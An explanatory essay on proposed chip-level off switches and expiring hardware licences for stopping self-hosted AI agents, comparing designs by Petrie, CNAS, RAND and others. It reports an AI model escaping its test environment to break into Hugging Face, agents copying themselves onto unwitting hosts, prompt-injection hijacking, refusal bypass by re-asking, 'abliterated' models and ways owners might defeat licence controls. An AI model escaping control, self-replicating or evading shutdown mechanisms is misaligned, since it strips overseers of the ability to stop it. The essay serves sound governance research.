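# A chip-level emergency off switch for dangerous self-hosted AI agents

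## Who can stop an AI agent that runs on its owner's machine

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as answering email, writing and running code, searching the web or buying things. Many agents run on the servers of the company that made the model, and that company can stop them by ending the service. It cannot do this to agents that run on hardware their owners control.

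A chip-level emergency off switch, or chip-level override, is a proposed mechanism inside the processor that would let someone other than the owner stop or slow the machine, for instance by refusing to renew an expiring licence. It is part of a wider debate about AI "kill switches" that intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill two days later.

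### Models, harnesses and open weights

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produces. A computer uses these numbers to turn input into text. On its own, the model cannot do anything else, such as open a mailbox or remember what happened last week.

An AI agent consists of a model and a second piece of software, called the harness. The harness sends the model a description of the task, carries out the action named in the model's reply, such as opening a web page or making a payment, and returns the result to the model for the next step. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the harness is like a stage and the model is like an actor, who can always be replaced by an understudy. If the connection to OpenAI drops, the harness can switch to Anthropic, then to Google, then to a Chinese model.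 Nguyen said a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code, which is reasonable for the basic loop, though commercial products are much longer.

An agent can leave the company's servers altogether only if its owner can get the model's weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish them. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A self-hosted agent is one whose model runs on hardware its owner controls.

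*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, gives several good reasons to run a model on one's own machine: the user's data stays there, the user can adapt the model to a particular job, running it costs only the computation, and no provider can change or withdraw it. That last advantage also makes a dangerous agent hard to stop. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or take the model down, but the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these powers on release because users can remove the safeguards and share copies.

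### Six places to stop an agent

A personal agent might read its owner's mail, pay her bills and order things for the house. Somebody could stop it at six points: the model provider, the agent software, the owner, the network and its online services, the electricity supply, and the chip. The table compares these points when a company runs the agent and when the agent runs on the owner's computer.

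| Stopping point | On a company's servers | On a machine at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can close the account or withdraw the model | Has no control; the weights are a file on the owner's disk |
| Agent software | The company can halt it or change it | Only someone with access to the machine can halt it |
| Owner | Can cancel the service and change her passwords | Can close the program and change her passwords |
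| Network and online services | The mail provider, bank and shops can lock her accounts | The same, and her internet provider can cut the line |
| Electricity | The data-centre operator can cut it | The owner can pull the plug; the utility can cut off the house |
| Chip | The operator controls the machines | An outsider would need an override in the chip |

Owners often move an agent onto their own machines in two steps. At first the owner runs only the harness on her laptop and pays a company for each call to its model. The company can still refuse the calls, but the harness can switch to a competitor, so Nguyen's understudy problem applies. Later she downloads an open-weight model and runs it herself, and then no provider can refuse the agent's calls.

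Online services lose the least control over an agent when it moves to its owner's machine. A model at home can keep running offline, but it cannot pay anybody. Every payment or message passes through a bank or a mail company that can block it. However, these companies have to notice the agent first, and one that logs in with its owner's passwords looks very much like the owner. Inside a business, the IT department can do better. The specialists IT Brew interviewed recommend giving each agent its own identity, sending its traffic through a gateway that flags odd behaviour, and issuing credentials that expire after a set time. A household could take some of these steps, but nobody requires it to.

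A person can stop a self-hosted agent by unplugging the machine that runs its model, if they know where the machine is and can get to it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping an agent in one building could be "trivially easy". That applies to people inside the building. Nguyen thinks that the only guaranteed kill switch for a harness scattered over many computers is to shut down the whole internet. That seems too strong for a self-hosted agent, because the harness may be tiny and may sit anywhere, but it is useless without a model, which has to run on a physical machine.

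The remaining option is a switch in the chip that an outsider could use, which is mostly still an idea. The Indian Express (2026) reports that some experts have suggested building kill switches into graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and that the design changes could take years. IT Brew mentions one hardware-level product already on sale, Nvidia's Sentry, which is meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries.

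### Three kinds of owner

Here, a rogue agent is one doing serious harm that its owner intends, fails to prevent or can no longer stop. Intervening at a given point may stop the agent in one of these situations but be useless in another.

A malicious owner wants the agent to do harm. He controls the agent software, the plug and the passwords, which are three of the six points where the agent could be stopped. The model's training to decline harmful requests gives little protection. When AISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

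The *careless or absent owner* would stop the agent if she knew what it was doing, but she is asleep or on holiday, or has forgotten that it is running. In our example, the agent is most likely to go wrong through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail that tells it to redirect a payment. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often this works. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. So an owner whose agent no provider monitors is also likely to have one that is easier to hijack.

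In the *unwitting host* case, the agent has copied itself onto machines whose owners do not know it is there. Each owner could switch the machine off, and would be glad to, but doesn't know there is a reason to. If the agent has copied only its harness and still calls a company's model, that company can cut it off. To run without any provider, it must also copy the model's weights. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a 17-gigabyte model takes about 23 minutes to copy, and a 1.4-terabyte model takes about 31 hours. The receiving machine must also be capable of running the model.

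### What hardware the models need

Memory is the main limit. The weights must be in memory that the processor can read quickly, and the number of bytes needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. According to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, most people at home run versions compressed to about four bits, which cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size. At four bits, the formula gives 13.5 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion parameters, but such files are usually 16 gigabytes or more because compression leaves some of the numbers at higher precision.

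Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the top of the range. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at four, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it. A company with a server room has a better chance. *Skymizer and MiTAC run 2.8 trillion parameter AI model on server* (2026), a press release from Skymizer and MiTAC Computing, describes fitting the previous version, Kimi K3, into one air-cooled server with eight accelerator cards and two terabytes of memory, though the two vendors had not yet validated the design.

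Smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, estimates that the model runs on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as the ageing RTX 3090. It considers 32 gigabytes comfortable and says 48 removes most of the compromises.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | Machine |
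|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4.9 GB | Everyday PC with 16 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 16–19 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Over 80 GB | Small AI workstation with 128 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | About 600 GB | Server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | About 1.4 TB | Large server or several |

New software is moving these boundaries. The Japanese column *GPT-4o級モデルが自宅のPCで動いた！ ローカルAIの常識を変える「Strata」* (新, 2026) describes running the 125-billion-parameter model in the table on a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card and 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory, even though those boundaries would rule it out. This is possible because the model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters (here 6 billion) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Strata, a program released in September 2026, divides the weights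 between the graphics card, the main memory and the solid-state disk. The PC produced about 80 tokens a second, well above the five to ten that Engadget gives as reading speed. The model's file name labels it "abliterated", hobbyists' term for a model from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests.

None of this takes much skill, either. In Windows Central's *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, a reporter with a new Nvidia-powered laptop went from opening a browser to chatting with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model in about five minutes.

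However, running a model is easier than getting good work out of it. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) tested Google's small Gemma 4 models on a MacBook. All three sizes handled single tool calls almost perfectly. Only the smallest was tested on six tasks that required the agent loop. It passed three, or five when it could write notes to itself before answering. That is good enough for sorting mail but falls short of what a determined criminal would want.

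### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. Both results can be right, because CAISI measured one Chinese model on its own aggregate score, while Epoch measured the leading open-weight models on a different one.

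*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models, dated 3 December. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Raschka compares only public releases, and laboratories may have had stronger models in private.

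Hacking skill matters more in a dangerous agent than average ability across tasks, and open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's July analysis covers only cyber tasks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about anything else. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July.

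The evaluation company Vals tested AI models in simulated break-ins, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites WIRED. An open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and a restricted-access OpenAI model met 81%. An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with the OpenAI model.

All these figures describe the largest open models, which need a server. The lag is longer for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's results, put it at "a year or less" in August 2025. Consistent with this, Engadget cites rankings from April 2026 in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the medium setting of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. An agent on a home computer is therefore likely to be several months to a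 year behind the best models available to rent, and a well-funded owner with a server can narrow that to a few months.

Supporters of a chip-level off switch argue that somebody should be able to order its use because it is the only way left to stop a dangerous self-hosted agent when the owner is malicious, careless or out of reach and every other defence has failed. Opponents argue that nobody should have a standing power to switch off everyone's agents, even for emergencies.

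## How a chip could be made to stop

### Why a stop command is not enough

The simplest off switch would be a command that an authority sends to the dangerous machine, telling the chip to shut down. That could work if the machine is online and its owner is asleep or on holiday. It fails against a malicious owner, because everything that reaches the chip passes through equipment he controls. He can unplug the network cable, and the model will keep running. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot be sent reliably to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

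If the owner blocks a stop command, the chip receives nothing, just as if no command had been sent. Designers therefore make the chip run only if it has recently received permission, and stop when that permission runs out. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off. The owner can still block messages, but blocking the next permission makes the chip stop.

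The permission is an expiring licence, a small file that the issuer signs cryptographically with a private key. The chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one, so the check needs no outside connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes two loops that run at different speeds. In the slow, online loop, somebody decides whether to sign the next licence. In the fast, offline loop inside the chip, a meter compares the work done with the amount the licence allows. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that even a machine with no network connection could get its renewals by physical delivery.

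An expiring licence works even if someone blocks the stop command. But while a stop command affects only the machine that receives it, a licence has to be renewed regularly by every owner of a covered chip, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Their machines also stop if the issuer's system breaks down.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie's design is the most detailed one so far. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block works independently and goes through the same cycle:

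1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip sends it to the issuer, probably through the owner's computer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
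5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero it halts, and only a new licence can restart it.

The nonce is there to stop an owner from reusing a licence. To check that nonces would practically never repeat, Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, with every block getting two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences (the paper has 36 trillion, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion). There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old one is around one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

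Each block controls a small operation that the chip needs, such as adding two numbers or choosing where to send a packet of data. If some of these operations fail, the whole computation comes out wrong. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip, one by one, without damaging the circuits next to them, whereas attackers in computer security usually have to succeed only once.

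The blocks take up little room. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, calls 40,000 transistors per block tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that protecting such a circuit against physical attacks takes extra area, power and design work, which the budget leaves out. The criticism is fair, but it does not rule out the design. If every block were three times as big, 10,000 of them would still occupy only 1.5% of an H100. On a consumer chip with a quarter as many transistors, the share would be 6%, and using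 1,000 blocks instead would cut it to 0.6%.

Placing the blocks may be harder than finding room for them, because engineers would have to put thousands of them along the chip's data paths without slowing the chip down. Petrie accepts that this could complicate the layout. A faulty block could also stop an honest owner's chip.

A random nonce does not identify the chip that produced it, which leaves another gap if the aim is to stop one particular agent. An issuer that wants to refuse one owner and approve the rest needs some other way to tell whose chip a nonce came from. Petrie deliberately leaves out how the issuer decides. Some of the paper's alternative blocks would help, because they contain a unique number or a secret that the issuer also holds.

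### Whom the off-switch is supposed to resist

The main adversary Petrie considers is a well-funded non-government group, such as a secret billion-dollar project with experts in chip hardware, that wants to unlock many chips without anyone noticing. The more ambitious version of the design would also withstand a state that has the chips in its possession and attacks them openly. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

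To protect against unknown weaknesses, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the whole chip. Some would use cryptography that should survive quantum computers. Others would use no cryptography and would instead compare parts of a long secret that the factory stored in the block. To guard against sabotage at the factory, auditors would check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

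The stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That scale makes sense if the worry is frontier model training, as it is for most researchers in this field. But a self-hosted agent may need only one gaming card, or a single server with eight accelerators. An attack too slow and expensive to repeat on 10,000 chips might still be worthwhile on eight.

Ansari makes a similar distinction between adversaries. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in the software and the licence checks. Well-resourced private groups could attempt some physical attacks, and states with specialised laboratories could take individual chips apart. Ansari is reassured that states could not do this to thousands of chips, but that is less reassuring if the danger is one server. Petrie's redundancy still helps here because it applies within each chip, so even a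 single chip would require a great deal of delicate work. Defeating the off-switch would probably be far beyond a household or an ordinary criminal, but a government laboratory with a single machine to unlock would be much harder to stop.

### Other places to check the licence

A licence check could arrive much sooner if it went into the firmware, the low-level software a manufacturer installs on its chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version. Each licence contains one chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip accepts the licence if the signature is genuine, the identity is its own and the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about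 eight days at 1,410 megahertz, the speed of Nvidia's older A100.

Two features make this possible on chips people have already bought. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the licence check. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has both. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a demonstration would take three months and a sturdier version six months, that deployment was possible within a year, and that a hardware version would follow in two to four years.

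The firmware design has one check where the embedded off-switch has thousands, so it is weaker against someone who can tamper with the chip. The firmware design also requires the chip to keep a record of used licences that the owner cannot rewrite, and the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses up one bit, weekly licences for five years need about 260 bits and six-hour licences need about 7,300. A chip with too little memory could instead generate a fresh request each time, as the embedded off-switch does, but this makes the system more complex.

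The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a sturdier arrangement in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a hardened security module, which would block the chip unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its operating licence were up to date. CNAS compares the licence to a product key for commercial software. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically, without needing to monitor what the chip's owner was doing.

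*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the check to a separate chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything else, inside a sealed enclosure that also holds the AI chip's memory. It could monitor all the data and instructions going in and out, so it could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model, as well as turn the AI chip on or off. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

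The guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if the update did not arrive. At that interval, a chip cut off from updates would run for another month and a half on average, which is far too slow for an emergency. The interval is adjustable, though, and the processor could also enforce ordinary operating licences.

A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered blocks, but the whole safeguard then depends on it. All the AI chip's traffic must also pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding the parts to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. This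 would be quicker than waiting for a new chip design, but an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip.

### Slowing the chip down

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes an offline-licensing scheme from RAND in which a graphics processor drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. According to Ansari, RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers. A slowed chip may still be able to run a screen or save a file, so an honest owner whose renewal doesn't arrive loses less than if the chip stopped completely.

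The same is true of a rogue agent. The gaming PC running Strata, described earlier, produced about 80 tokens a second. If limiting its chip to 1% slowed it in proportion, it would produce 0.8 tokens a second, or roughly 69,000 a day. A task that takes a million tokens would go from three and a half hours to two weeks. That would cripple a long hacking attack, but an agent could still write a few fraudulent emails or approve a payment. A hundred refused chips would also have the combined power of one normal chip, so an owner with a large server room would keep a useful amount of computing power.

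In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) studied adjustable slowdowns. Their Princeton team simulated a chip modelled on the A100 and restricted parts of its memory system, including the cache, a small, fast store for data the chip will soon need again. A language model first reads its input and then writes its answer one token at a time, and these two stages depend on the cache in different ways. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced reading speed by 80% but writing speed by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced writing speed by 80% and reading speed by 3%. Slowing both stages would require a combination of restrictions.

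The restrictions mostly spared other work. The team ran six programs that had nothing to do with language models, from scientific simulation to graphics, and most slowed down much less. Simply switching off some of the chip's cores hurt nearly everything equally. The change is also fast. Even the slowest restriction took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

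However, an 80% cut is mild compared with RAND's 99%. The gaming PC would still produce 16 tokens a second and finish the million-token task in under 18 hours. Ma and Forzani see throttling as a way to allow time for an investigation when nobody is yet sure that the AI is dangerous.

The paper also leaves open what would trigger the slowdown. One option is a detector inside the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour, which depends on advances in understanding how models work. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, but the paper acknowledges that an adversary might try to block it, a weakness the stop command shares. A designer could avoid this by making the chip run slowly by default and requiring a current licence for full speed, which would amount to RAND's scheme with a gentler penalty.

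| Design | Where the check happens | What happens without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | Thousands of blocks across the chip | The chip stops |
| Petrie's firmware licence | The manufacturer's signed firmware | The chip stops |
| RAND's offline licence | The graphics processor | It falls to 1% of its performance |
| CNAS's operating licence | A security module on the chip | The chip stops |
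| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | It blocks the AI chip |
| Ma and Forzani's throttling | The chip's memory system | No licence; a trigger slows AI work by up to 80% |

### How long a refused chip keeps running

After the issuer decides to refuse an owner a new licence, the owner's chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If licences last seven days and every chip renews only when its licence runs out, the chip will run for up to seven more days, and for three and a half on average. With six-hour licences, the maximum falls to six hours and the average to three.

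The table shows this for several licence lengths, along with the number of signatures the issuer would have to produce if a billion devices contained the override. A billion is a round number for a scheme that covers ordinary computers as well as data centres.

| Licence length | Average time left | Longest time left | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 130 |
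| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1,650 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 11,600 |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 46,000 |

Shorter licences make the switch faster but make chip users more dependent on the issuer. If the issuing system went down for three hours, half the chips on six-hour licences would stop. After six hours all of them would have stopped, including those in hospitals and power companies unless those were exempt. With weekly licences, a six-hour outage would stop fewer than 4% of chips.

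If chips renewed their six-hour licences every three hours, they would all survive an outage of up to three hours. But a chip that was refused renewal would then keep running for four and a half hours on average instead of three, and the issuer would have to sign 93,000 licences a second. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore a broken connection or to deliver licences by satellite or on a storage device. With licences that long, the off-switch could take days to stop an agent.

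The signature rates are also based on one signature per device, but the embedded off-switch needs one for each block. With a thousand blocks per chip, a billion devices would need 1.65 million signatures a second on weekly licences and 46 million on six-hour ones. Even Petrie's example of a million chips, with two licences a day for every block, would need about 23,000 a second. The number would fall sharply if one signature could cover all the nonces from a chip, but each block would need extra circuitry to check it. A system designed for data-centre chips would therefore need some redesign to cover home computers.

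Switching computers off further increases the number of licence requests. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. A family that turns its PC off every night would need a new licence every morning, however long the old one had left to run. If a billion devices each needed a new licence every day, the issuer would receive an average of 11,600 requests a second, with a peak in the morning.

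These figures treat a licence as a number of hours, but the embedded off-switch counts operations. An idle chip uses none of its allowance as long as it stays on. If a licence allows enough operations for six hours of work at full speed, an agent that keeps the chip busy a tenth of the time could make it last 60 hours. A seven-day licence would last ten weeks. Many personal agents spend most of the day waiting for something to happen. A malicious owner could also save his allowance for when he needs it.

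The firmware design is better in this respect because clock cycles more closely track the time a chip spends switched on. But a chip can store several licences in advance, to spare honest owners interruptions, so an owner with four unused weekly licences could carry on for up to five weeks after being refused more. Petrie suggests that the issuer should ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for the guarantee processor. This would allow a licence to expire on a fixed date no matter how much work the chip had done, which seems clearly better for an emergency switch than counting operations.

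### What exists today

No chip on sale contains Petrie's blocks. Ansari rates embedded off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as requiring research and development, the third step on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari defines mechanisms at this step as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari separately rates remote disablement as "speculative" on political grounds, because many countries would object to another country being able to turn off their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing as an option governments might choose in the future if the risks warrant it.

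CNAS points out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have much of what a licence system needs. iPhones use these features to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use them to catch cheats. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, has signed firmware, and can prove to an outsider what firmware it is running. It also counts its own operations, although Nvidia intended those counters for finding faults and gave software access to them.

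Manufacturers built these features mainly to protect an owner from other people, but an off-switch has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as he likes. According to Ansari, RAND found that existing protections do not defend the operation of the graphics processor itself against physical attack. CNAS calls hardening chips against such attacks the main technical challenge and estimates that it would take the leading companies 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and Petrie and colleagues say that very strong physical security could take several years. All these estimates start when the chip companies begin serious work and exclude the further years before new chips replace old ones.

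They also apply mainly to data-centre chips. CNAS suggests only limited mechanisms for consumer graphics cards, in case governments start to restrict their export. A gaming card that runs a 27-billion-parameter agent at home is therefore outside the main plan. A firmware update might add a mechanism to some cards sooner, but only if the cards have the right security features, the manufacturer writes the update and the owner installs it.

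## The case for a halt in the chip as the last defence

Putting an override in every capable chip would take years and would make honest owners depend on an issuer. Supporters think this is worth accepting because a dangerous agent might one day run where nothing else can stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* calls kill switches a possible "last line of defense". Except for CNAS's licensed chip, the tools it describes need a company that controls the agent or its credentials. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI system to watch its own agents and alert staff, and Salesforce sells a switch that blocks an agent's credentials.

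### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument has seven premises:

1. Some self-hosted agents will be able to do catastrophic harm. This is an empirical claim about the future.
2. Some owners will not stop such an agent, or will be unable to. This is also empirical, and hard to doubt if millions of people run agents.
3. The company that made the model has no hold on the agent. This follows from the definition of a self-hosted agent.
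4. Sometimes every other defence will fail too, including online services, the police and the electricity supply. This is empirical and disputed.
5. Every agent needs computation, so stopping all the chips it runs on stops the agent. This is a fact about how computers work.
6. Somebody could stop the right chips in time. This is empirical and disputed, and it depends partly on coverage, the share of capable hardware that contains the override.
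7. The harm prevented would outweigh the harm done by a standing power to switch off other people's computers. This is partly a value judgement and partly an empirical question about abuse, theft and mistakes.

If all seven are true, somebody should be able to order a halt. Supporters don't need to show that most agents are dangerous or that most owners are reckless, because one sufficiently terrible case would be enough. But in that same case, the agent must be catastrophic, its owner must be unable or unwilling to stop it, all the other defences must have failed, and the machine must contain the override.

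### Why deterrence would not be enough

The philosophical basis for the argument predates today's agents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", anybody could build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Governments couldn't prevent easy nukes by keeping the method secret, because other scientists would rediscover it, or by confiscating the materials, because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see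 what would happen.

Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence. Most people who might commit a serious crime don't, because they expect to be caught. But a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million.

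Suppose ten million people own hardware that could run a catastrophic agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of attackers is ten. If the owners' choices are independent, the probability of at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, or 99.995%. Halving each owner's chance would only reduce this probability to 99.3%.

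Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a particular technology. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous invention would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everybody, so he treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers would then cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because about four factors of ten separate a million people from the world's population, and a halving covers less than a tenth of that range.

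This reasoning applies only if the danger is very large. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. A technology could cause this by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. An agent that helps its owner steal from a few bank accounts falls far below Bostrom's threshold.

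Bostrom's general remedy for technologies like easy nukes is preventive policing, which means intercepting people before they act. In the paper's most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings in real time. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. An off switch in the chip would be much less intrusive, though somebody would still have to find out which machine to stop, or else stop them all. Unlike the glass and batteries needed for easy nukes, which are available everywhere, advanced chips come from a small number of manufacturers, who could build in a control before selling them.

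Bostrom leaves open whether the world is in fact vulnerable. He mentions AI only as one of several technologies that might become a black ball, so applying his argument to self-hosted agents extends it. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the underlying worry. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and warns that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that disaster is approaching steadily, but it is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who worries about a single invention that might arrive without any earlier trend.

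### From data centres to home computers

Compute governance is the attempt to control AI through the chips it needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". It argues that nobody can reliably predict how an advanced AI system will fail, so testing it for dangerous abilities may miss something. The computation used to train it is much easier to measure, and developers can't build a frontier model without a great deal of it.

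Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button combines several measures. Chips would have built-in limits on computation or need offline licences, and large clusters could shut down automatically if they exceeded a threshold. A registry would track chips and their buyers, and governments would control exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues think all of these are necessary, because rules are useless without enforcement, and people would be tempted to cheat if nobody checked that they complied. They don't assume that the technology or the political will already exists.

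Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds far beyond the reach of a home computer, including 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach its threshold. A single H100 would take more than 300 years to reach the training threshold. They expect regulators to lower the limits as training becomes more efficient, but even a limit a thousand times lower would be far above anything a gaming card could reach.

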